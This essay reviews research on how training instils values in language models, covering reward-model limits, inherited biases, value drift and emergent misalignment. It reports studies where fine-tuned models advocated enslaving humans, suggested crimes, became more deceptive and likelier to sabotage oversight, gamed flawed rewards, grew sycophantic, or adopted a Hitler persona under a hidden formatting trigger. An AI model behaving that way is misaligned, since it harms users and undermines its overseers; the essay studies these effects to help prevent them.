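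To check that this wasn't just a sampling problem, Razin and colleagues used classifiers with so few possible outputs that they could compute the gradient exactly. They trained each classifier to spread its probability over several labels for every input, then rewarded only one label. For some inputs, the rewarded label was not one of the labels used in the earlier training. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on these inputs in a reasonable time, although it did well on the others. Supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum reward on both groups of inputs.

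In another experiment, a small language model was trained to answer questions about stories. It reached an average reward of 0.10 with reinforcement learning alone, compared with 0.54 when supervised fine-tuning came first. Larger updates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output did not help. A supervised phase with 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual training steps was enough to reach 96% of the reward that followed a full phase.

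Those language models are small and old, but later work found the same effect in larger ones and traced part of it to the reward model. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly while giving almost the same score to all the answers a language model is likely to write. They built a perfectly accurate reward model with this flaw and used it to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The language model improved more slowly than it did with less accurate reward models that spread their scores more widely.

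Across the six reward models compared, improvement after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with the reward model's accuracy on the language model's own answers. Improvement was measured with another strong reward model as a substitute for human judgement. Accuracy still matters, because with longer training on an inaccurate reward, the improvement stops sooner and may reverse.

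A reward model that scores honest answers 0.01 points higher than dishonest ones would rank them correctly in any test, but at $\beta = 0.05$, even perfect optimisation would multiply the odds of honesty by only 1.2. Reward variance also depends on the language model, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to the answers one language model tends to write but similar scores to another's. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the best reward model depended on the starting language model.

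### New abilities or sharper old ones

If reward can act only on what a model already produces, it may be unable to teach the model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems whose answers a program can check. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

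Whether a trained model outperforms its base model can depend on how many attempts each gets per problem. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts, and after training it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model's average success rate is 45%, against 5% for the base model. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

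Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several families of models. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. They concluded that training made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but reduced the range of problems they could solve.

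Lucky guesses might have inflated the base models' scores, so the researchers read the working for the hardest solvable questions in a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 questions it got right, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The researchers also found that distillation, in which a model learns by imitating a stronger one, could extend the range of problems a model solves.

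Whether a model can already do something is a matter of degree. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts it would write any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their base models succeeded within a practical number of attempts. Still, for someone who needs one reliable answer, raising a model's success rate from one in a thousand to nine in ten amounts to giving it a new ability.

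The result may also depend on the training method. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the opposite claim for curriculum training, in which task difficulty changes as the model learns. Trainers can also reveal part of each solution, as in the chained parity task. This gives the model extra information, so the method's success on that task doesn't contradict the claim that a final reward alone mostly sharpens existing abilities.

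In the training runs Yue and colleagues tracked, longer training raised average accuracy but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. They call for continued scaling and better exploration. Because they used open models and the training methods of early 2025, their results don't settle what much longer runs or better exploration can do.

Sharpening may be all that trainers need for many familiar values. A base model's training text includes honest, flattering and cruel replies, and the model can write all three, so reward can make the honest ones more common. Sharpening is less likely to work for behaviour that people seldom write down, such as an assistant telling its developers that their ratings are wrong. Trainers may have to demonstrate such behaviour before they can reward it.

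Narrowing can also make a value harder to change later. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to be honest or flattering, and trainers mistakenly give flattery one extra point, with $\beta = 0.1$. At the optimum under this reward, about one answer in 22,000 is honest. The trainers then notice the mistake and give honesty the extra point instead, keeping the same $\beta$ but measuring the penalty from the flattering model. The second round exactly cancels the first, so its optimum is only even odds. Learning also starts about 5,500 times more slowly than it would from even odds.

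### Inherited preferences in reward models

Reward models are also shaped by earlier training, since developers usually build them from language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the original language model's preferences persist in the reward model's scores.

Researchers studied ten leading open reward models, six based on Meta's Llama 3 family and four on Google's Gemma 2. They used 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing ever in one word and half for the worst, with the wording varied. They then compared how each model ranked words from a list that psychologists use to measure two broad concerns, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family".

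The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did as answers to the "best thing" questions, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the "worst thing" questions. The effects were medium-sized and relative, since even the Llama models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

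The reversal suggests that the scores reflect what the models treat as good, not just which words they favour. A second word list, covering five moral concerns, gave less clear results. Like communion words, words about care ranked higher in the Gemma models as the best thing and lower as the worst. But words about authority ranked higher in the Llama models as answers to both questions, which looks more like a general tendency to favour those words than a value.

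Three of the four Gemma reward models were also much larger than any Llama one, and the developers had used different data and methods. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the underlying language models. Small Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words, both after instruction training and after pretraining alone.

They also used DPO's implicit reward, which comes from rearranging the KL-penalised solution. For two language models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, $\beta \log(\pi_2/\pi_1)$ is, up to a constant, the reward that would have turned the first into the second. The raw ratio gives extreme values for words that neither model would write, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities. With a small Gemma model as the first and a small Llama model as the second, the highest-scoring answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest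 thing ever?" was "Freedom". "Love" came second to last, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models they tried, and the gap generally grew with model size.

Finally, they trained their own reward models from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, using identical data and settings. One pair learned from Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons. The others learned from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection, Unified Feedback. In the Skywork runs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then persisted.

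| Reward models compared | Comparisons in training | Gap in agency and communion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Open, and generally smaller with more data |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Much reduced |
| Qwen against Llama or Gemma | About 100,000 | Still open |
| Llama and Gemma, with a method that preserves the original model's ability to write text | Over 630,000 | Still wide |

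The choice of dataset made little difference. Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, favoured communion even more than Gemma, and its preference didn't fade during training on Skywork. Another group trained the reward models in the last row, and Christian and colleagues suggest that the training method itself may have protected the inherited preferences.

Reward models may keep their original values because the preference data contained little information about them. Ordinary comparisons are between answers to programming questions or requests for advice, and seldom require a choice between freedom and love. Where the comparisons don't distinguish two values, the reward model's preference between them depends on the starting model, much as the choice between two answers does when they earn equal reward. The experiments don't show how many comparisons directly about agency and communion it would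 take to close the gap.

One-word answers are also a narrow test. They let the researchers score every word in the list, but a model's preference for "Freedom" over "Love" may not predict its advice to someone deciding whether to leave a family business. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar patterns in longer answers. They trained only small models themselves, although they found the differences between the underlying language models at sizes up to 70 billion parameters.

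An inherited preference in a reward model adds to any preference in the language model it trains. Suppose a language model already favours agency, and its reward model scores answers that favour agency 0.2 points higher than its trainers intended. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.05$, that error alone multiplies the odds of such an answer by about 55. Weakening the penalty would reduce the influence of the language model's starting preferences but increase that of the reward model's.

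### When values change during training

Several researchers have measured values repeatedly during training to see when they change. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied the choice between truth and kindness. The models read short stories, such as one where someone has baked a cake and a friend who thinks it deserves one star has to say how it tasted. They then picked from eight replies, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight a model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to care about one or the other.

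Researchers trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on each of two preference datasets, using either DPO or PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. In all eight combinations, the largest changes came in the first quarter of training. As expected, a dataset that stressed harmlessness led to more weight on kindness, and one that stressed truthfulness and following instructions led to more weight on information. But Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama with both datasets and both algorithms.

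One exception was the balance between honesty and kindness that the models' responses seemed meant to project, which ended up about the same in all four PPO runs but still differed between the two models under DPO. The models' developers had already instruction-trained them before these runs, so the persistent differences may not come from pretraining. Each run made only one pass through the preference data, so longer training might have brought the models closer together.

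In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) started from models that had only been pretrained, so they could separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of later training. They asked 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, barely changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supporting answer by 15 points.

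About 72% of the WildChat examples on immigration were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. The models picked up these tendencies as they learned to follow instructions, although neither dataset was designed to teach views on immigration.

Preference training on two standard datasets then changed the stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, though support on the topic of climate change rose by 20 points under PPO. They attribute the small effect to a low "value gap", meaning that the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed mainly in style.

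To test this, they had a larger model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts from the same two datasets, then trained models to prefer one side. With DPO, the probability of a supportive answer on immigration rose by 53 points when support was the preferred side. When opposition was preferred, the model moved only partway towards it, since it had rarely opposed immigration before. A few thousand pairs that clearly differ in values can therefore change a model more than a much larger ordinary dataset, which supports the view that inherited values often last because the feedback doesn't address them.

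With the same pairs, PPO hardly changed the model in either direction. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and a smaller $\beta$ did allow larger changes. With DPO, however, they report that a smaller $\beta$ kept the model closer to where it started. The exact solution predicts the opposite for a fully trained model, so training was probably incomplete. DPO's gradient is proportional to $\beta$, so a small $\beta$ may have slowed training.

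Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports similar evidence from much larger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It compares versions that had only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining with the production models, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two versions behaved very similarly on a range of safety tests that measured, among other things, how often they cheated on a programming task, answered harmful requests and chose the wrong action in a moral dilemma.

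The researchers had not expected this result and caution that it may not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini. It also doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning could have changed these properties, because the rewards may have depended little on them.

Removing bad examples from supervised fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly as a way to control the properties that this training sets, according to Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*. The researchers investigated traits including negative emotion, confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a highly contrived test. Evidently, a model can acquire a trait from data even after developers have removed the examples that visibly show it.

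### Reverting after alignment training

Later training can also undo a value that earlier training instilled. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji and colleagues describe pretrained models as elastic, meaning that the models resist moving away from their original distribution and, once moved, return quickly if further training pushes in the opposite direction. They explain this by treating training as data compression. A model has seen far more text in pretraining than in alignment training, so fitting the pretraining text worse harms overall compression more than fitting the alignment data worse.

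"Language Models Resist Alignment" tested for resistance by fine-tuning models with supervised learning and saving copies along the way. It then compared training an earlier copy on a later copy's outputs with training a later copy on an earlier copy's outputs. Training the later copy back towards the earlier one gave a lower training loss for every model and dataset.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two directions use different training data. Even a model that fits both datasets perfectly will have a lower loss on the more predictable one. The lower loss might therefore reflect how predictable the earlier data are, rather than the model's tendency to return to its earlier state.

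The evidence that models return to their earlier behaviour is more direct. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises another of Ji and colleagues' findings, that models trained on more aligned examples behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on bad ones. The paper proposes that examples conflicting most with the aligned model's predictions do the most to trigger this return. If so, developers could leave those examples out when fine-tuning an aligned model.

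Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) note in *Objective Matters* that fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment even when the new data are benign. A company that fine-tunes an honest assistant to answer questions about its products might therefore make the assistant less honest, even if none of the training examples are dishonest.

Ji and colleagues' models returned to their earlier behaviour when trained on different data, so this isn't instinctive drift. Their experiments on resistance also used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether a value instilled by reward is easier or harder to undo than one learned from examples.

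## Which values take hold, and which others come with them

Developers usually want to instil a value such as honesty or fairness, which is broader than a stance on immigration. They need to know how much feedback this takes and what else the training will change.

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, trained models on 15 values, one at a time, and measured whether each value took hold and which others came with it. They define a value as a trait that shows in a model's text, as curiosity shows in follow-up questions. A model can express a value in this sense without basing its choices on it.

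### Fifteen values in eight models

Arora and colleagues pooled four public preference datasets and had a small Mistral model list the values that each answer expressed. For each target value, they kept the pairs in which exactly one answer expressed it and used DPO to train models towards that answer, reversing the original preference where necessary. They trained eight open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo and Mistral families. Three were base models, and the other five had already been through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant.

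They then gave each model 6,360 writing requests on 212 political topics, for example an essay or a bad rap song about regulating cryptocurrency, and used the Mistral model to label the outputs. In some conditions, they also instructed the model to express the target value through a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The table gives the share of outputs that expressed the target value, averaged over the 15 values, with the lowest and highest model in each group.

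| Method | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.4–1.9% | 2.7–3.0% |
| Prompt only | 1.2–1.9% | 16.2–53.8% |
| Training only | 5.4–10.5% | 3.9–4.5% |
| Prompt and training | 18.7–27.4% | 21.5–56.4% |

Training without a prompt raised the rate in post-trained models by only one or two percentage points. Adding training to a prompt raised it by three to six. Base models did not respond to the prompt before training, but afterwards, training and the prompt together had a much larger effect than training alone. Training may have taught them to follow the prompt. However, the prompt-only test of base models also left out the chat format that the trained ones received, so the format may explain part of the increase.

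The rates for individual values are only for prompt and training combined, and they depend on DPO's constant $\beta$. "Labels confirmed" is the share of sampled training answers in which at least one of three human annotators also saw the value.

| Value | Training pairs | Labels confirmed | Expressed, β = 0.9 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 66,509 | 38% | 57% | 71% | 69% |
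| Honesty | 31,483 | 84% | 16% | 25% | 59% |
| Creativity | 30,779 | 73% | 10% | 22% | 51% |
| Curiosity | 15,758 | 54% | 8% | 14% | 25% |
| Fairness | 12,418 | 69% | 39% | 47% | 82% |
| Personalisation | 11,598 | 82% | 6% | 9% | 30% |
| Engagement | 8,899 | 83% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Legality | 8,543 | 94% | 19% | 20% | 38% |
| Privacy | 6,425 | 77% | 12% | 15% | 50% |
| Open-mindedness | 5,826 | 78% | 16% | 17% | 55% |
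| Humour | 5,211 | 80% | 11% | 13% | 28% |
| Justice | 3,590 | 79% | 50% | 50% | 59% |
| Discretion | 2,628 | 63% | 5% | 5% | 28% |
| Deception | 1,780 | 97% | 9% | 9% | 6% |
| Violence | 637 | 99% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Arora and colleagues describe these rates as averages over all eight models, but the numbers don't match. At $\beta = 0.1$, the setting they used for their main results, the 15 rates average 21.5%, while the mean of the eight models' own averages is 33.5%. The post-trained Llama model released by Meta averages exactly 21.5%, so the rates may be for that model alone.

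### Why justice did better than curiosity

At $\beta = 0.1$, justice appeared in about half of the outputs after training on 3,590 pairs, and curiosity appeared in 14% after training on 15,758. (The second figure is from the paper's table, but its text gives over 150,000.) Arora and colleagues conclude that models pick up some values more easily than others. They may be right, but these rates are a poor measure of how easily a model picks up a value.

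A large $\beta$ keeps a model close to where it started, so the rates at $\beta = 0.9$ mostly reflect the prompt and the topics rather than training. The rate for justice was already 50% at that setting. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.01 added 9 points for justice and 17 for curiosity, so by this measure curiosity was easier to instil. Fairness, honesty and creativity each gained more than 40 points.

The choice of topics probably matters a good deal, because it is natural to discuss justice in an essay about fascism or environmental policy, and a model asked to write an essay has little reason to ask follow-up questions.

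More data didn't always produce a larger gain. Open-mindedness gained 39 points from 5,826 pairs, while empathy gained 12 points from 66,509, though empathy had less room to rise. Label quality may explain some of the differences. The annotators often confused curiosity with engagement, and they confirmed empathy in only 38% of cases, perhaps because people expect assistants to sound empathetic and notice empathy only when it goes beyond that. Deception and violence had the most accurate labels but didn't rise. They also had the least data, and safety training had already pushed the post-trained models away from both.

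Using the same Mistral model to label both the training pairs and the test outputs is also a problem. If it mislabelled a stock phrase as justice, training would teach the phrase and the test would count it as justice.

### Values that appeared together

Models trained and prompted for honesty also expressed respect and transparency. Creativity came with innovation, empathy with understanding, and justice with fairness and equality. Some of this overlap comes from word choice, because the labelling model chose its own words and either "justice" or "fairness" could describe much the same essay. The published lists also show the most frequent values, not the ones that increased, and most lists include empathy or understanding whatever the target was.

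Base models trained for deception expressed it more than any other value, while post-trained models also trained for deception most often expressed transparency and accountability.

Comparisons with the untrained models show more about side effects. On 500 harmful instructions, models trained for empathy, honesty or legality refused more often, although their training pairs didn't come only from safety data. Models trained for violence or deception refused less often, and those trained for creativity refused least often of these. Models trained for any of the 15 values, including justice and open-mindedness, were more empathetic in tone and more inclined to validate the user's opinions and feelings, which Arora and colleagues connect with sycophancy. The models had the system prompt during these tests, so it is unclear how much of each change came from training.

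### What the size principle predicts

These models learned from conversations on many subjects. Trainers might instead reward a judgement in one narrow area and want it to stay there. A well-known principle from research on human learning suggests that it would.

In Bayesian concept learning, a learner weighs each candidate concept by its prior, which is how probable it seemed beforehand, and its likelihood, which is how probable it makes the examples. If the examples are random draws from a concept $h$ that covers $|h|$ cases, the likelihood of $n$ examples is

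$$P(\text{examples} \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}$$

Smaller concepts that fit the examples therefore get a higher likelihood, and their advantage grows with every example. This is the size principle, which the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum illustrated with a number game. A learner sees a few numbers between 1 and 100 that belong to a hidden concept, and has to judge which others belong to it. If the numbers are 10, 30, 60 and 80, they fit both "multiples of ten", which covers 10 numbers, and "even numbers", which covers 50. Each example favours "multiples of ten" by a factor of 5, and all four together favour it by a factor of 625, because four random even numbers would rarely all end in zero. A learner who started out thinking "even numbers" 20 times as probable would still favour it by 4 to 1 after one example, but would favour "multiples of ten" by about 31 to 1 after four.

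The same reasoning applies to values. If 5% of an assistant's conversations are medical, and ten randomly chosen examples of approved bluntness are all medical, the size principle favours "be blunt about medicine" over "be blunt" by a factor of $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion.

But language models don't usually learn from examples in this way. Trainers choose the questions, and fine-tuning typically adjusts a model to predict only the answers. "Be blunt" and "be blunt about medicine" give the same answers to medical questions, so they have the same likelihood and the factor of 20 doesn't apply. The same is true of policy-gradient training, whose updates depend on the probability of an answer given the question. The size principle therefore gives little reason to expect narrow learning here, and the outcome depends on which concept the model's inductive bias favours.

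In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn compared people with language models on the number game. A Bayesian model described people's answers better than it described the language models' answers. People moved flexibly between rules and similarity and could generalise from one example, while the language models relied more on mathematical rules and needed more examples.

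### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that narrow training can have broad effects. They used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and in some of them advocated enslaving humans. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

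Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. After learning to give bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on good advice in the same areas had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously absurd advice.

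Wang and colleagues also found broad misalignment after reinforcement learning. This matters because a model trained by imitation might only be copying the malice of whichever model wrote the bad examples. They rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers in four areas. The model received only a score, but it still became broadly misaligned in many of the runs. They infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

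Under reinforcement learning, a version of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than the safety-trained one, whereas safety training made no meaningful difference to GPT-4o under supervised fine-tuning. This may be because a model's starting behaviour matters more when it learns from its own outputs. That would fit the role of coverage in policy-gradient training, which can only reinforce outputs the model already produces.

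Training a model on bad behaviour in one area doesn't always make it broadly misaligned. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice was bad, but only once three quarters of the code was insecure. A model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks didn't become broadly misaligned by their main measure, though it did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

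Researchers also disagree about how well the usual tests measure misalignment. Most of these tests follow the original study, which used a small set of questions and had a language model judge the answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that the results depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off scores, and that such tests can count lost ability as misalignment. They tested eight open models and 13 training datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

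*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it sensitive to superficial features of the data. At first, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of that speed depended on the length of the training answers. When the lengths were equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Wang and colleagues had reported a similarly quick recovery with about 120 examples of secure code. Their result may have a different cause, but answer length is worth checking there too.

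### Why the general solution is easier to learn

Harmless training data can also have broad effects. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 requests to name a bird, each answered with a 19th-century name. The model then behaved in other conversations as though it were in that century. It cited the telegraph as a major recent invention and said there were 38 American states. A model trained to use the old German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia behaved as though it were in Germany in the 1920s to 1940s.

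They explain this in Bayesian terms. Let $D$ be the training data. Then

$$P(D \mid \text{old-fashioned always}) \approx P(D \mid \text{old-fashioned about birds}) \gg P(D \mid \text{modern})$$

The data rule out the modern assistant but fit the other two possibilities equally well: a 19th-century speaker, and someone who turns into one only when naming birds. The model's prior therefore determines which of the two it learns. Betley and colleagues suggest that this prior comes from pretraining. GPT-4.1's pretraining data include many texts by 19th-century speakers, but none by someone who becomes one only when naming birds. They acknowledge that this is an explanation after the fact, and they have no general theory for predicting how a model will generalise from a new dataset.

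Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues measured the preference for the general solution more directly. As Betley and colleagues report, for the same performance in training, models trained on harmful medical advice needed a larger parameter norm (the overall size of the change to the parameters) to learn a narrow version of the misalignment than a general one. The essay *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* summarises a related result, that the general solution consistently reached a lower loss on the narrow training data.

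A toy model shows why a general solution can need smaller weights than a narrow one. Let a network's leaning towards bad advice be $3u + vm$, where $m$ is $+1$ for medical questions and $-1$ for all others. The weight $u$ controls a general trait that the network already represents strongly, hence the factor of 3, and $v$ controls a weaker signal that distinguishes medical questions from others. Suppose training requires a leaning of 1 on medical questions and includes no other questions.

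- The purely general solution is $u = 1/3$, $v = 0$, with a squared norm of 0.11.
- The purely narrow solution is $u = 1/6$, $v = 1/2$, with a squared norm of 0.28.
- Gradient descent from zero reaches $u = 0.3$, $v = 0.1$, which gives a leaning of 0.8 on every other subject.

If the two signals were equally strong, gradient descent would reach $u = v = 0.5$, and the leaning on other subjects would be zero. In this model, how far a judgement spreads therefore depends on how strong the signal for the general trait is compared with the signal for the distinction the trainers want. This is another case of the preference for simple functions.

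The toy model also suggests a remedy, which is to include other subjects in the data and require the model to answer those normally, so that only the narrow solution fits. Betley and colleagues trained a model to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler in answers with unusual formatting, while 97% of the data were ordinary helpful answers without that formatting. The model adopted the persona only for questions with the unusual formatting. Trainers can evidently confine a behaviour to one context, but they have to include examples of normal behaviour in other contexts.

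The effects of some training spread less far. According to *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training on liberal or conservative conversations had weaker effects on questions that were further in meaning from the training data, although it still affected results on a test of gender bias. The effects were narrower when models were trained on documents that presented claims about factory farming or the gig economy as fact. This training changed how the models talked about those subjects, but not what they did on related tasks.

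Models trained on identical data can generalise differently from run to run. Betley and colleagues trained models to act as particular US presidents when the prompt contained a code that included the president's number. With some random seeds, the models extended the pattern to presidents they hadn't seen in training, but with other seeds they stayed at chance. The training loss looked much the same in both cases, so it couldn't be used to tell which concept a model had learned.

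### The persona account and its rivals

The best-known explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning selects a character. During pretraining, a model learns to write in the character of many kinds of people, including malicious ones. Training on bad medical advice strengthens a malicious character because this makes the advice more probable, and that character also affects the model's answers on other subjects, such as money and world domination.

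Wang and colleagues looked for such voices with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into separate features. They compared about 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning and tested the ones whose activation had increased most. They named one the "toxic persona" feature because it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the activations of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. The feature also became more active when 5% of the training data was bad, before any misbehaviour showed in their tests. The reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes wrote in their working that they were playing a "bad boy" or some other persona.

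In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature in one model made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Strengthening randomly chosen features that fine-tuning had changed almost never had this effect. The web documents that most strongly activated the harmful features included stories about villains and accounts of domination and abuse.

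Vetter and colleagues found that training on villainous documents from pretraining caused little misalignment, although it should cause more if training on bad advice works by strengthening a villain from pretraining. When they turned the documents into answers to suitable questions, keeping the human wording, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a run where a third of the answers were incoherent. Training on new answers that a language model wrote on the same themes produced rates of about 10% with far less incoherence. In Gemma 3, model-written answers based on random documents led to a rate of only 4%, so the villainous content did contribute.

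Fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role instead of creating a new one. On this view, training on a story about a villain strengthens the model's villain persona but doesn't attach it to the assistant. The experiments behind this hypothesis don't yet show whether it or some other peculiarity of text written by models explains the results.

Other explanations don't involve a persona. Vetter and colleagues mention one by Minegishi and colleagues, based on how models store features. A model has more features than it can store separately, so strengthening one partly strengthens those stored near it. Training a model to give bad advice might then also make it toxic because the features for the two are close together, whether or not a toxic persona would make the bad advice more likely.

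The broader account, in which pretraining makes some generalisations easier to learn than others, includes personas as a special case. It also fits an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish. The model began to take Israel's side on political questions, and features related to Israel in general became more active. It seems a stretch to call this a persona. *An Emergent Mirage* suggests that some of the reported misalignment may reflect quirks of the data and the tests rather than a stable change inside the model.

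### Changing the stated reason for the behaviour

The same training examples can teach something different if their context changes. In the original insecure-code experiments, giving the requests an educational purpose reduced the misalignment. The persona account explains this easily, since a teacher who writes flawed code for a class doesn't have to be malicious.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this into a method. Before supervised fine-tuning, they add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, and they remove it afterwards. In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without the added instruction, the model picked up both habits. With "You always speak in Spanish" in front of each example, it still answered other questions in English, but often in capitals.

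Giving models the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, examples of cheating on tests, and a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each case. The instruction had to describe the trait. Telling the model that its code often contained subtle errors worked, but a closely matched instruction that didn't mention errors did not.

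Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. This resembles blocking in animals, because the instruction already predicts the trait and leaves little error to learn from. They tested the idea by first teaching a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the direct instruction. A similar test with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals, was less successful.

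A different paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), tried to predict the size of the effect from how strongly an instruction brings out the trait before training. Suppose the training answers score 8 out of 10 for brevity and the model normally scores 3. Ordinary training has to add 5 points. If an instruction to be brief brings the model to 7, training has to add only 1. If the instruction brings it to 10, training has to reduce brevity, and the model may end up wordier than it began. This happened in one of the experiments, and the paper calls it over-inoculation. When the method worked well, a model trained on answers that were both playful and brief learned nearly all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity.

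Inoculation makes a trait depend on context more than it removes the trait. Tan and colleagues could still elicit broad misalignment from their inoculated models fairly easily with other system prompts, including one that only described the security of the model's code. Trainers also have to know which trait to name, and few people would have anticipated a model behaving as if it were in the 19th century. Tan and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, but they cite work by Azarbal and colleagues in which a similar change of context made models exploit flawed rewards less in reinforcement learning.

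### Training on a described character

If models generalise by character, developers could try to choose the character. Arora and colleagues describe one such method, called character training, by Maiya and colleagues. A large model demonstrates a persona, such as a loving or sarcastic one, and a smaller model learns to imitate it. The smaller model then trains further on its own outputs.

Training a model to have a described character may also give it traits the description doesn't mention. Ibrahim and colleagues trained several models to be warmer and more empathetic, which also made them more sycophantic and less accurate on factual and medical questions. Arora and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy when they trained for empathy. They think this is because they used existing preference data, while Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite answers to sound warmer. Two datasets for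 what sounds like the same value can therefore have different side effects.

A model can also adopt a persona that its training data only hints at. Betley and colleagues wrote 90 question-and-answer pairs containing facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and true of many other people, but a model trained on them all adopted Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned.

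In another experiment, researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator, the robot that protects people in the later films of that series. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the model sometimes adopted the goals of the killer Terminator from the first film, which is set in that year. The training data never mentioned those goals. One of the later films also shows the robot protecting someone in 1984, so the model could just as reasonably have stayed benevolent.

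## How to test whether a concept is learnable

Betley and colleagues discovered what their Terminator data had taught the model only by training it and then asking it questions with different dates. Developers need a more systematic method. A concept is learnable, for a given model and training method, if a practical amount of training can instil it. When training fails, the network may lack the concept, learn it too slowly or have learned a competing concept. These failures require different tests.

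### Probes and their controls

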